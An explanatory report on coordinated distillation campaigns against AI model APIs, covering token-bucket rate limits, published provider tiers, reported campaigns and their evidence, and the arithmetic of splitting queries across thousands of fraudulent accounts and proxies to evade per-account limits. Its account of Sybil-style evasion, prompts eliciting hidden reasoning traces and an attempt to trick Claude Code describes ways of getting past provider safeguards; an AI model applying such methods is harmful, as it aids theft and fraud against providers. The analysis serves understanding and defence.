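# How coordinated API extraction hides from rate limits: many accounts, resellers and residential proxies

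## What is API extraction, and what is a rate limit built to do?

API extraction means copying an AI model's abilities through the interface its owner sells to customers. An organisation sends the model a very large number of requests, keeps the answers, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set rate limits, which cap how quickly a customer may send requests. These limits have not prevented large-scale extraction. The biggest campaign in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved more than 151 million requests in three months. This is largely because of what the limits count and whom they count it against.

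### Requests, tokens and accounts

An API, or application programming interface, lets programs use a provider's service without going through the chat window built for people. Because a program can send requests continuously and save every answer, the API is the natural way to collect answers in bulk. Companies report the size of extraction campaigns in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer.

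Providers measure text in tokens, which are often a short word or part of a longer one, and they base both bills and limits on token counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page about one of the company's leading models, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An exchange with 1,000 tokens each way therefore costs six cents.

A customer opens an account, typically with an email address and a way to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic bill API customers by organisation, which can be a firm with hundreds of staff or one person at home. An organisation can divide its work into projects, which Anthropic calls workspaces. A key is a long secret string that a program attaches to every request so that the provider knows which organisation to charge. One organisation can hold many keys, and anyone who steals a key can spend its owner's money. People also use "account" loosely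 to mean whichever of these units has its own limit.

### Distillation, with and without permission

The training half of extraction is distillation. Researchers give a capable "teacher" model inputs, collect its responses, and train a "student", usually a smaller model, on the pairs. At each point in a response, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student to make the token the teacher wrote more likely. After enough pairs, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on inputs it was not trained on.

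A teacher model can supply more than text to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillers who had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric, and others who wanted tens of thousands of distinct tasks from it. Grades and tasks are both useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Distillers also value the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working through a problem, because it contains the steps as well as the result. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, partly to make harvested transcripts less useful for training.

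None of this is suspect in itself. Anthropic points out that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Even when three US security agencies warned about Chinese distillation campaigns in September 2026, they recognised the technique as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Paying customers may also do some training on another company's model. OpenAI's *business terms* have allowed it for models that classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them, and for fine-tuning (further training) models that OpenAI offers.

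Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using the service to train competing AI models. OpenAI's services agreement has a similar ban, and also forbids customers from buying or selling API keys or circumventing rate limits. A rate limit is therefore a contractual rule as well as a technical mechanism, and a customer who gets around it is in breach even if the system never refuses a request. A company that signed up under its own name, paid its bills and trained a competing model on the answers would still break these terms, but without hiding its identity.

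Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a laboratory in China cannot sign up honestly. Such laboratories generally get access through proxy services, which forward requests so that the recipient sees the proxy and not the sender. According to Anthropic, the operators of these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses.

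Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorisation. Anthropic is an injured party, and its definition leaves some cases unclear. A start-up that trains a competing product on a few thousand answers has broken the terms of service, but it is hardly running an industrial campaign. The two cases differ in scale, which a rate limit measures, so a rate limit looks at first like the obvious defence.

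### The token bucket

The standard form of rate limit is the token bucket, which Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's guide for developers, names as its method. (The tokens in the name are permits to send a request. They have nothing to do with tokens of text, although a provider can run a second bucket that counts text.)

The bucket holds at most B permits. The provider's system adds permits at a steady rate r until the bucket is full, and every request uses up one permit. A request that arrives when the bucket is empty does not go through. At the start of any stretch of time t the bucket contains at most B permits, and during that stretch at most rt new ones arrive, so the number of requests that pass can never exceed

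B + rt.

B sets the size of the largest burst, and r sets the long-run rate. Dividing the bound by t gives an average rate of at most r + B/t, which falls towards r as t grows.

Suppose a bucket with B = 50 and r = 50 a minute starts full, and a program sends 120 requests at once. The first 50 pass immediately and empty the bucket. The other 70 wait for new permits, which arrive every 1.2 seconds, so the last request waits 70/50 = 1.4 minutes, or 84 seconds. This matches the formula, since 50 + 50 × 1.4 = 120. Over a full day, the same bucket would pass at most 50 + 50 × 1,440 = 72,050 requests.

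AI companies reject requests over the limit with a 429 error rather than queueing them, so the customer's program has to try again later. The error response often includes how long to wait. Retrying repeatedly without waiting does not help, at least at OpenAI, where failed requests also count towards the limit.

A simpler scheme would count requests and reset the counter at fixed times, as Google does with its daily quotas at midnight Pacific time. But a customer limited to 50 requests a minute could then send 50 just before a reset and 50 just after, getting 100 through in a second or two. The bucket above needs a full minute to admit 100. A smaller bucket smooths traffic further. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, which is equivalent to using a bucket that holds one permit.

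### What the providers allow

Real limits are far above 50 a minute. The table gives the limits for Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's guide, and for OpenAI's Astra models, from OpenAI's *Rate limits*, as of late November and early December 2026. Both companies sort customers into tiers and raise the limits with each tier.

| Provider and tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Spending cap a month |
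|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 in, 300,000 out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 in, 800,000 out | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | $5,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 |

A customer has to stay under all the caps at once, and for a small customer the monthly spending cap limits total use far more than the per-minute caps do. At six cents an exchange, the $500 monthly cap on OpenAI's Build tier covers about 8,300 exchanges, which the per-minute caps would allow in under twenty minutes.

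Google shows customers their request limits in its developer console, while its public guide to the Gemini API lists spending limits. As of July 2026, Google caps spending over any ten minutes at $10 in the lowest paid tier and $200 in the two tiers above it. It also sets an overall billing cap that starts at $250.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how fast traffic may grow. Anthropic lets an organisation exceed its recent peak by only a fixed step each minute. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every fifteen minutes. It may refuse requests from customers who grow faster, even if they are within their other limits.

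All of these caps apply per customer, but each provider defines a customer differently. Anthropic applies them to the organisation, OpenAI to the organisation and the project, and Google to the project. Creating extra keys doesn't raise the cap, because keys in the same project or organisation share an allowance. None of the three guides lists a cap per IP address, though the companies may well have unpublished limits.

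The caps also don't apply separately to each user of an app. Everyone who uses an app built on OpenAI's API shares the allowance of the firm that built it, and OpenAI recommends that such firms set their own limits for each user to protect against high-volume misuse.

### Capacity, cost and fairness

All three companies give protection against abuse as one reason for their limits. The other reasons they give are to keep servers from overloading, to share capacity fairly among customers and, at Anthropic and Google, to save customers from unintended bills. The limits are much better designed for these other purposes than for preventing copying.

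When many requests open with the same long passage, the provider can store the passage in processed form and reuse it, which is called caching. For most purposes, Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache toward its rate limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of its input in the cache can process 10 million in total each minute. This exemption makes sense if the limit is meant to ration computing power, since reused text needs little of it, but would be odd if the limit were meant to restrict how much a customer can draw out of the model.

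The companies also sell bulk collection of answers. Customers who can wait for their results can submit requests in batches, under separate limits. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, even from customers in its Start tier. OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch work. A firm with a million old support tickets to sort has good reason to use such a service, so high volume alone is weak evidence that a customer is copying the model.

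The limits also rise as customers spend more, which a control against theft would not normally do. OpenAI automatically moves an organisation up a tier when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500, and the token limit for the Astra models is 40 times as high in the top of these paid tiers as in the lowest. A record of payment is some evidence of good faith, though, and Google requires a wait after the first payment as well as spending, three days for its second paid tier and thirty for its third. The clearest security measure in the published rules is Anthropic's Evaluation tier, where new organisations may start with limits below the standard ones until they have built up some history. Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

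### One actor, one identity

OpenAI's example of abuse is a malicious actor who floods the API to overload it. The load itself is the harm in that case, so a cap on load is a sensible remedy. In extraction, the harm comes from the total number of answers an actor collects. A student model trained on ten million answers learns the same thing whether they came through one account or a thousand. To restrict that total, a provider would need to limit each actor, but its limits apply to each organisation or project. Those limits restrict the actor's total only if each actor has one identity, or at most a few.

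Where that holds, the limits restrain extraction. At six cents an exchange, the $200,000 monthly limit on OpenAI's Grow tier allows about 3.3 million exchanges a month, or 10 million in three months, roughly a fifteenth of the largest campaign in Anthropic's report. This comparison is rough because it applies one company's prices to another's traffic, and customers with negotiated contracts can have higher limits or none. An extractor with a single ordinary account would have to collect far less, take years, or ask the sales department for a higher limit and explain what it was for.

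Nothing in the token bucket limits each customer to one identity. The bound B + rt applies to each bucket separately, regardless of who controls it, and computer scientists call the deliberate use of many identities against such a rule a Sybil attack. Honest customers mostly keep to one identity because their spending and history add up in one place and earn them higher limits, and a business that outgrows its tier can ask for more. A laboratory that is barred from signing up has no such reason to stop at one. Any identity it uses is already false, and a good record under a false name is useful only until the provider notices.

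## Which campaigns have been reported, and how good is the evidence?

By the end of September 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government had all published accusations of large-scale extraction, most of them against Chinese companies. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic. The companies' reports agree well enough to make it very likely that laboratories have used thousands of accounts at once. The evidence about which laboratory sent which requests, and which models it trained on the answers, is much less complete. The US government's version also contains dates that cannot be right.

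### The accusations in order

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In February 2026, Google reported more than 100,000 prompts that looked like an attempt to replicate the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English, and said its systems had detected the attack in real time. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee, in a disclosure quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, adds that the Chinese actors OpenAI described were trying to recreate the whole process of training a model.

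In its February report, Anthropic attributed a total of more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.

The White House made the same accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about an even larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with the e-commerce group Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, soon accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, as The Insider reported in Russian in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели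 Kimi K3*.

Three more accusations followed in September. On the 8th, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) gives its official number as AA26-251A. Two days later, Anthropic reported on seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

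OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. It had first noticed a little activity at the start of July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

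The table lists the campaigns with published totals. In every case, the company that owns the model made the accusation. Several campaigns used requests designed to make the model write out its hidden reasoning traces.

| Model, date of report (2026) | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | What they sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 12 February | Unnamed actors | – | over 100,000 | – | Reasoning in languages other than English |
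| Claude, 23 February | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Claude, 23 February | Moonshot | – | over 3.4 million | hundreds | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| Claude, 23 February | MiniMax | – | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Claude, 10 June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
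| Claude, 10 September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the peak day | Reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| Claude, 10 September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, answers to its customers' requests |
| Claude, 10 September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning traces |
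| Claude, 10 September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, grading and cleaning of data, cyber skills |
| Claude, 10 September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Training data built from its users' coding sessions |
| GPT, 30 September | People linked to Moonshot, at least in part | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000, later 15,000 | Reasoning traces |

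"Agentic" here means the model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, makes the GLM models, and Xiaomi, best known for its phones, makes the MiMo models. In its September report, Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude and that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic gave no totals for either company.

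### What the totals count

The totals in the table cover such different periods that they are a poor guide to how fast each company was collecting exchanges. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days average about 860,000 a day. Moonshot's total is nearly twice as large, but it was spread over three months, so its average is only 250,000 a day. Xiaomi averaged 20,000 a day.

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they cannot be added, but they allow a rough check. If the June letter covered all the traffic up to 5 June, traffic over its 45 days averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At most 28.8 million of the later 151 million exchanges then date from that period, leaving at least 122 million for the 56 days to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. This fits the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. It also means that daily traffic more than tripled after the period in the letter,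 unless Anthropic's second count included accounts it had missed the first time.

Also, not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days in June, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already distilled. Alibaba used Claude for help with its own AI research as well as for distillation. Moonshot's total comes from an operation that also passed its customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least a portion of those exchanges, so it may not have saved all of them.

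OpenAI's count was narrower, covering only requests that matched one pattern on two days. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI added that these attempts were not necessarily successful. The largest total in the table is more than 9,000 times OpenAI's, but some of that gap comes from different counting methods.

Traffic that arrives through a proxy service is also hard to attribute. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic has not published its rule for deciding which exchanges belong to the campaign, or an estimate of the error.

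### How the companies traced the accounts

A provider that accuses a company of coordinated extraction is claiming both that many accounts worked together and that the company was behind them. Coordination is easier to establish because the provider can observe it directly. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw accounts sending synchronised traffic in identical patterns and sharing payment methods. Unrelated customers would be very unlikely to do all of this by chance. Coordination also matters more than attribution for judging rate limits.

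In its February report, Anthropic linked accounts to companies partly by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If many accounts connect from the same address, or from one that a laboratory is known to use, they may have a common owner. Proxies weaken this inference because one proxy can serve many customers. Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Addresses alone may therefore identify the proxy service more reliably than the laboratory using it.

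Anthropic's most specific links between the campaigns and particular people came from request metadata, the information sent alongside a prompt, which typically includes the time, the account and the software used. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has not said which details matched. An impostor could plant a rival's details, but would have had to do so consistently across the campaign's 3.4 million exchanges.

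For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with what it calls infrastructure indicators, presumably the servers and network equipment behind the traffic, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Plenty of honest customers also switch quickly to a new model, and AI companies launch products so often that some launch will fall near almost any burst of traffic. Timing is useful for confirming a suspicion based on other evidence, which is how Anthropic used it here.

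Anthropic's inference about Xiaomi relies more on timing. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, extended it, and sent most of its distillation traffic to Claude just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests Xiaomi may have run the trial to gather conversations it could replay through Claude. That is a claim about motive, and a company might extend a free trial simply because it was popular.

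Anthropic also says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. This would be valuable corroboration if the partners reached their conclusions independently, but Anthropic does not name the partners or the cases.

In September Anthropic again claimed high confidence, but did not explain its methods for each laboratory. Some of the details suggest that it had another source of evidence, probably engineers at some of the laboratories who asked Claude for help with the extraction and so described the work to Anthropic. Anthropic knew why Zhipu's employees had switched from Fable to older models, and how DeepSeek's software chose which customers' requests to pass on. It also says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software. Evidence like this would be hard to explain away, but Anthropic has published very little of it.

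OpenAI gave the least evidence for its attribution. The company said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI also did not disclose how many of the 15,000 users in the suspicious pattern had links to Moonshot. Moonshot's share could therefore be large or small.

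### Did the answers go into rival models?

A provider can see the answers it sends, but usually not what the recipient does with them. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its model, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could have watched some of the training directly. In other cases the link between collection and training is an inference, but a reasonable one, because few other purposes would justify millions of requests for worked-out reasoning.

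Kimi K3 is the case with the most outside evidence. Soon after its release, a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there. People post Claude's answers online, and Anthropic itself describes a trade in harvested transcripts, so Moonshot could have trained on Claude's words without sending Claude any requests. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the US claims, and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

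The US agencies nevertheless state flatly that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, which is the most specific public claim about how K3 was made. Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, does not support this. According to Anthropic, only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. The Moonshot traffic in the report went mostly to Opus, an older line of models. Moonshot also had little time. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic cut off public access to Fable in June after the Commerce Department restricted it. K3 came out in mid-July. However, Anthropic's report covers only selected cases, and the agencies may have intelligence of their own.

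The high-volume days OpenAI reported came more than a week after K3's release, too late to have contributed to that version of the model. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

It is even harder to establish how much distillation helped the accused companies. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a large effect is plausible. The agencies go further, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. But the number of answers a laboratory collects does not measure how much it depends on them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the laboratories can do.

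### The agencies' claims and the calendar

The advisory casts the widest net. In it, the agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their findings on each company consist mainly of models it allegedly queried and skills it wanted:

- DeepSeek collected data on reasoning, legal work, writing and agentic functions to train its R1 and V3 models. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.
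- Moonshot used GPT-4o data for its earlier Kimi K2 as well as Fable data for K3, with software engineering and mathematics among its targets.
- Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's software engineering and customer-service dialogue, among other things.
- MiniMax took reasoning and software-engineering data for its M2 model, and tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.
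- StepFun, a Shanghai company that does not appear in Anthropic's reports, worked on the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

In the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies don't explain how they traced the traffic, but they do name models, whose release dates are public. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after that, too late to have helped train the original R1 or V3: Claude 3.7 (February 2025), the two Gemini 2.5 previews (spring), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September).

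More generously, "R1 and V3" could mean the whole families. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released further models under the V3 name later in the year, so data from some of the listed models could have reached those versions. The agencies' dates would still be inconsistent, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, when the alleged distillation period ends.

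MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as one of the sources for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run for free, so Moonshot would not have needed an account, real or false, to collect its answers.

These look like the mistakes of someone who merged lists from different periods. They don't show that DeepSeek or MiniMax is innocent, but they do make the advisory weaker evidence. The agencies ask readers to trust unpublished evidence, so the parts readers can check should be right.

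### Accusers with a stake

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to close loopholes that give Chinese laboratories access to advanced chips, and to penalise laboratories that distil American models. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* notes that Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. The US government published the advisory weeks before planned talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping.

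On the other hand, some of the companies' disclosures are embarrassing to them. Anthropic admitted that much of Alibaba's traffic got through even after Anthropic had identified the campaign. This is modest evidence of candour, since a company inventing a threat could have chosen one that made it look better, but the admission also strengthens the case for government help.

The agreement between accusers is weaker evidence than it first appears, because they were not working in isolation. OpenAI and Anthropic each have records from their own platforms, and both pointed to DeepSeek in February and to Moonshot in September. But Anthropic was already drawing on industry partners in February, and in April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI also gave its July findings to the government. The agencies may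 have had independent intelligence, or they may have been repeating what the companies told them.

Outsiders could judge the evidence better if the companies published more of it. In the same September report, Anthropic listed web domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app operation so that others could look for them, but it published no such list for the laboratories. The companies have good reasons for holding back, since detailed evidence could help the operators avoid detection and logs can contain other people's private data. Letting an independent auditor inspect the records would avoid much of that risk.

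### How the accused have replied

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement when Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) appeared, the day after Anthropic's February report. Alibaba had not answered a request from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, for comment on the June letter when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. In that article, the expert Tian Feng rejected the accusation, calling it an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation less than three months after the article appeared.

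Moonshot denied in July creating K3 by distillation. It declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, according to NDTV Profit, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours. Silence under those conditions is weak evidence of anything, and even a company with a complete defence might prefer not to discuss its training data.

The Chinese government has said more. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance. The commerce ministry had already rejected the accusation about K3 in the summer. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of that statement, notes in its introduction that the ministry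 denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

In September the ministry returned to the second argument, saying that American developers have themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, so Washington calls the practice an attack only when Chinese companies do it. Anthropic's critics can add that music publishers are suing it for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. These are fair points about consistency. But the ministry's case, as National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* summarises it, concerns distillation as a technique and does not answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen credit cards.

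## How does splitting queries over many accounts defeat a limit on each?

A token bucket lets one account send at most B + rT requests in a campaign of length T. An actor with N accounts has N buckets, and can send at most

N(B + rT)

requests. To collect Q exchanges, the actor therefore needs

N ≥ Q/(B + rT)

accounts. Capacity rises in direct proportion to the number of accounts, so the thousandth is worth as much as the first.

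The cap on requests cannot be why the extractors used so many accounts. With the bucket from the earlier example (B = 50, r = 50 a minute), one account can send 2,160,050 requests in 30 days. Eight such accounts could send the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February in that time, but Anthropic found about 24,000 accounts. Real limits are looser still. At 4,000 requests a minute, the current figure for Anthropic's Start tier, one account could send 172.8 million requests in 30 days, more than Alibaba sent in three months.

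### Why use thousands of accounts?

Caps on tokens and spending explain some of it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, compared with 1,000 each way in the earlier examples. Anthropic's Start tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute, or 4.32 billion in 30 days. At that rate, 93 Start accounts could have produced 400 billion tokens in a month. This treats all of Lambert's tokens as output, which overstates the load because his estimate includes prompts.

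The spending cap is tighter. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, the tokens Lambert estimated would cost between $1.5 million (the low estimate, all input) and $20 million (the high estimate, all output). Start accounts can each spend $500 a month, so that is 3,000 to 40,000 account-months. Anthropic's 24,000 accounts fall within that range, but the comparison is rough because it relies on another company's prices and on caps from nine months later, and because customers with a good payment record can reach a higher tier. Anthropic's Scale tier has a cap of $200,000 a month, so 100 accounts there could spend $20 million in a month.

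An extractor could therefore run a very large campaign from a hundred accounts or fewer, if nobody looked at them. But each account would be among the platform's larger customers, under a false name, and all of them would be sending similar prompts. Each ban would also remove at least 1% of the campaign's capacity. The same traffic spread over 24,000 accounts looks like the work of many small developers, and each ban removes very little capacity.

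Anthropic's reading of the DeepSeek traffic supports this explanation. The company described the synchronised accounts as probable "load balancing", in which software sends each request to whichever account can best handle it, and suggested that DeepSeek wanted reliability and concealment as well as throughput. Splitting also gets round caps on how fast an account's traffic can grow, because a campaign can double in size by doubling its accounts while the traffic on each stays flat.

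All the keys in one organisation share its allowance, so an extractor needs many separate organisations. These seem easy enough to create, since the operators of the fraudulent dating apps in Anthropic's September report used what the company calls a fleet of throwaway organisations.

Splitting queries over many accounts can raise their cost. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a study of the Chinese grey market, Qian (2026) of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that services which switch accounts often lose the benefit of caching. A new account cannot reuse the text that the provider stored for the old one, so the user pays full price for it again. The added cost is small for short, unrelated questions but much larger for agentic work, where each step usually resends the whole history of the task. An extractor who wants such transcripts therefore has a reason to keep each task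 on one account.

### How little each account carries

The companies have published enough figures to work out averages for several campaigns. The table divides exchanges by accounts and by days.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | 857 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
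| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI's July case | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The highest of these averages, 857 requests a day, is 0.6 a minute, or a little over 1% of the 50-a-minute limit. The Zhipu average is the least certain, because Anthropic does not say whether all the exchanges it counted over ten days came from the 273 accounts.

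Averages can hide very uneven use. If a tenth of Alibaba's accounts had carried nine-tenths of the traffic on the peak day, those 350 accounts would each have sent about 7,700 requests, or 5.4 a minute, still well under a cap of 50. Sending requests in bursts makes more difference. An account that sent all its 857 requests within 15 minutes would average 57 a minute and have to slow down slightly, though a cap of 4,000 a minute would not affect it.

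The two Alibaba rows differ by a factor of more than 30, and much of the gap probably comes from how Anthropic counted accounts. The peak-day figure covers accounts in use on one day, while the April to June figure covers every account found over 45 days, including any that lasted only a day or two. A long campaign's average therefore understates how heavily each account was used while it was active.

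CNAS notes that the published totals also leave out campaigns that companies didn't detect or didn't disclose. The averages per account leave them out too, which probably makes rate limits look more effective than they are. Busy accounts are easier to find, so the accounts that nobody noticed may well have sent fewer queries each than those in the table.

An account's share of the campaign can also understate its total traffic, because proxy networks mix in other customers' requests. OpenAI's average of two requests a day counts only those that matched its extraction pattern, so the same users could have sent hundreds of others.

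### How many exchanges does a copy need?

If distillation took billions of exchanges, a cap on each account might still limit it. The Frontier Model Forum says in an issue brief that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the actor obtains and partly on the computing power available for training, but this doesn't establish how many outputs are enough. Anthropic has not said how many exchanges produced the gains in its own research, only that the campaigns in its September report collected more. The smallest total in that report is Xiaomi's, at 400,000 exchanges.

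In the January 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace and an answer from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, then a leading reasoning model, on competition mathematics. The researchers had collected traces for 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on all 59,000 brought little further gain.

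In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, its own reasoning model. About 600,000 involved reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, did much better on mathematics than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone.

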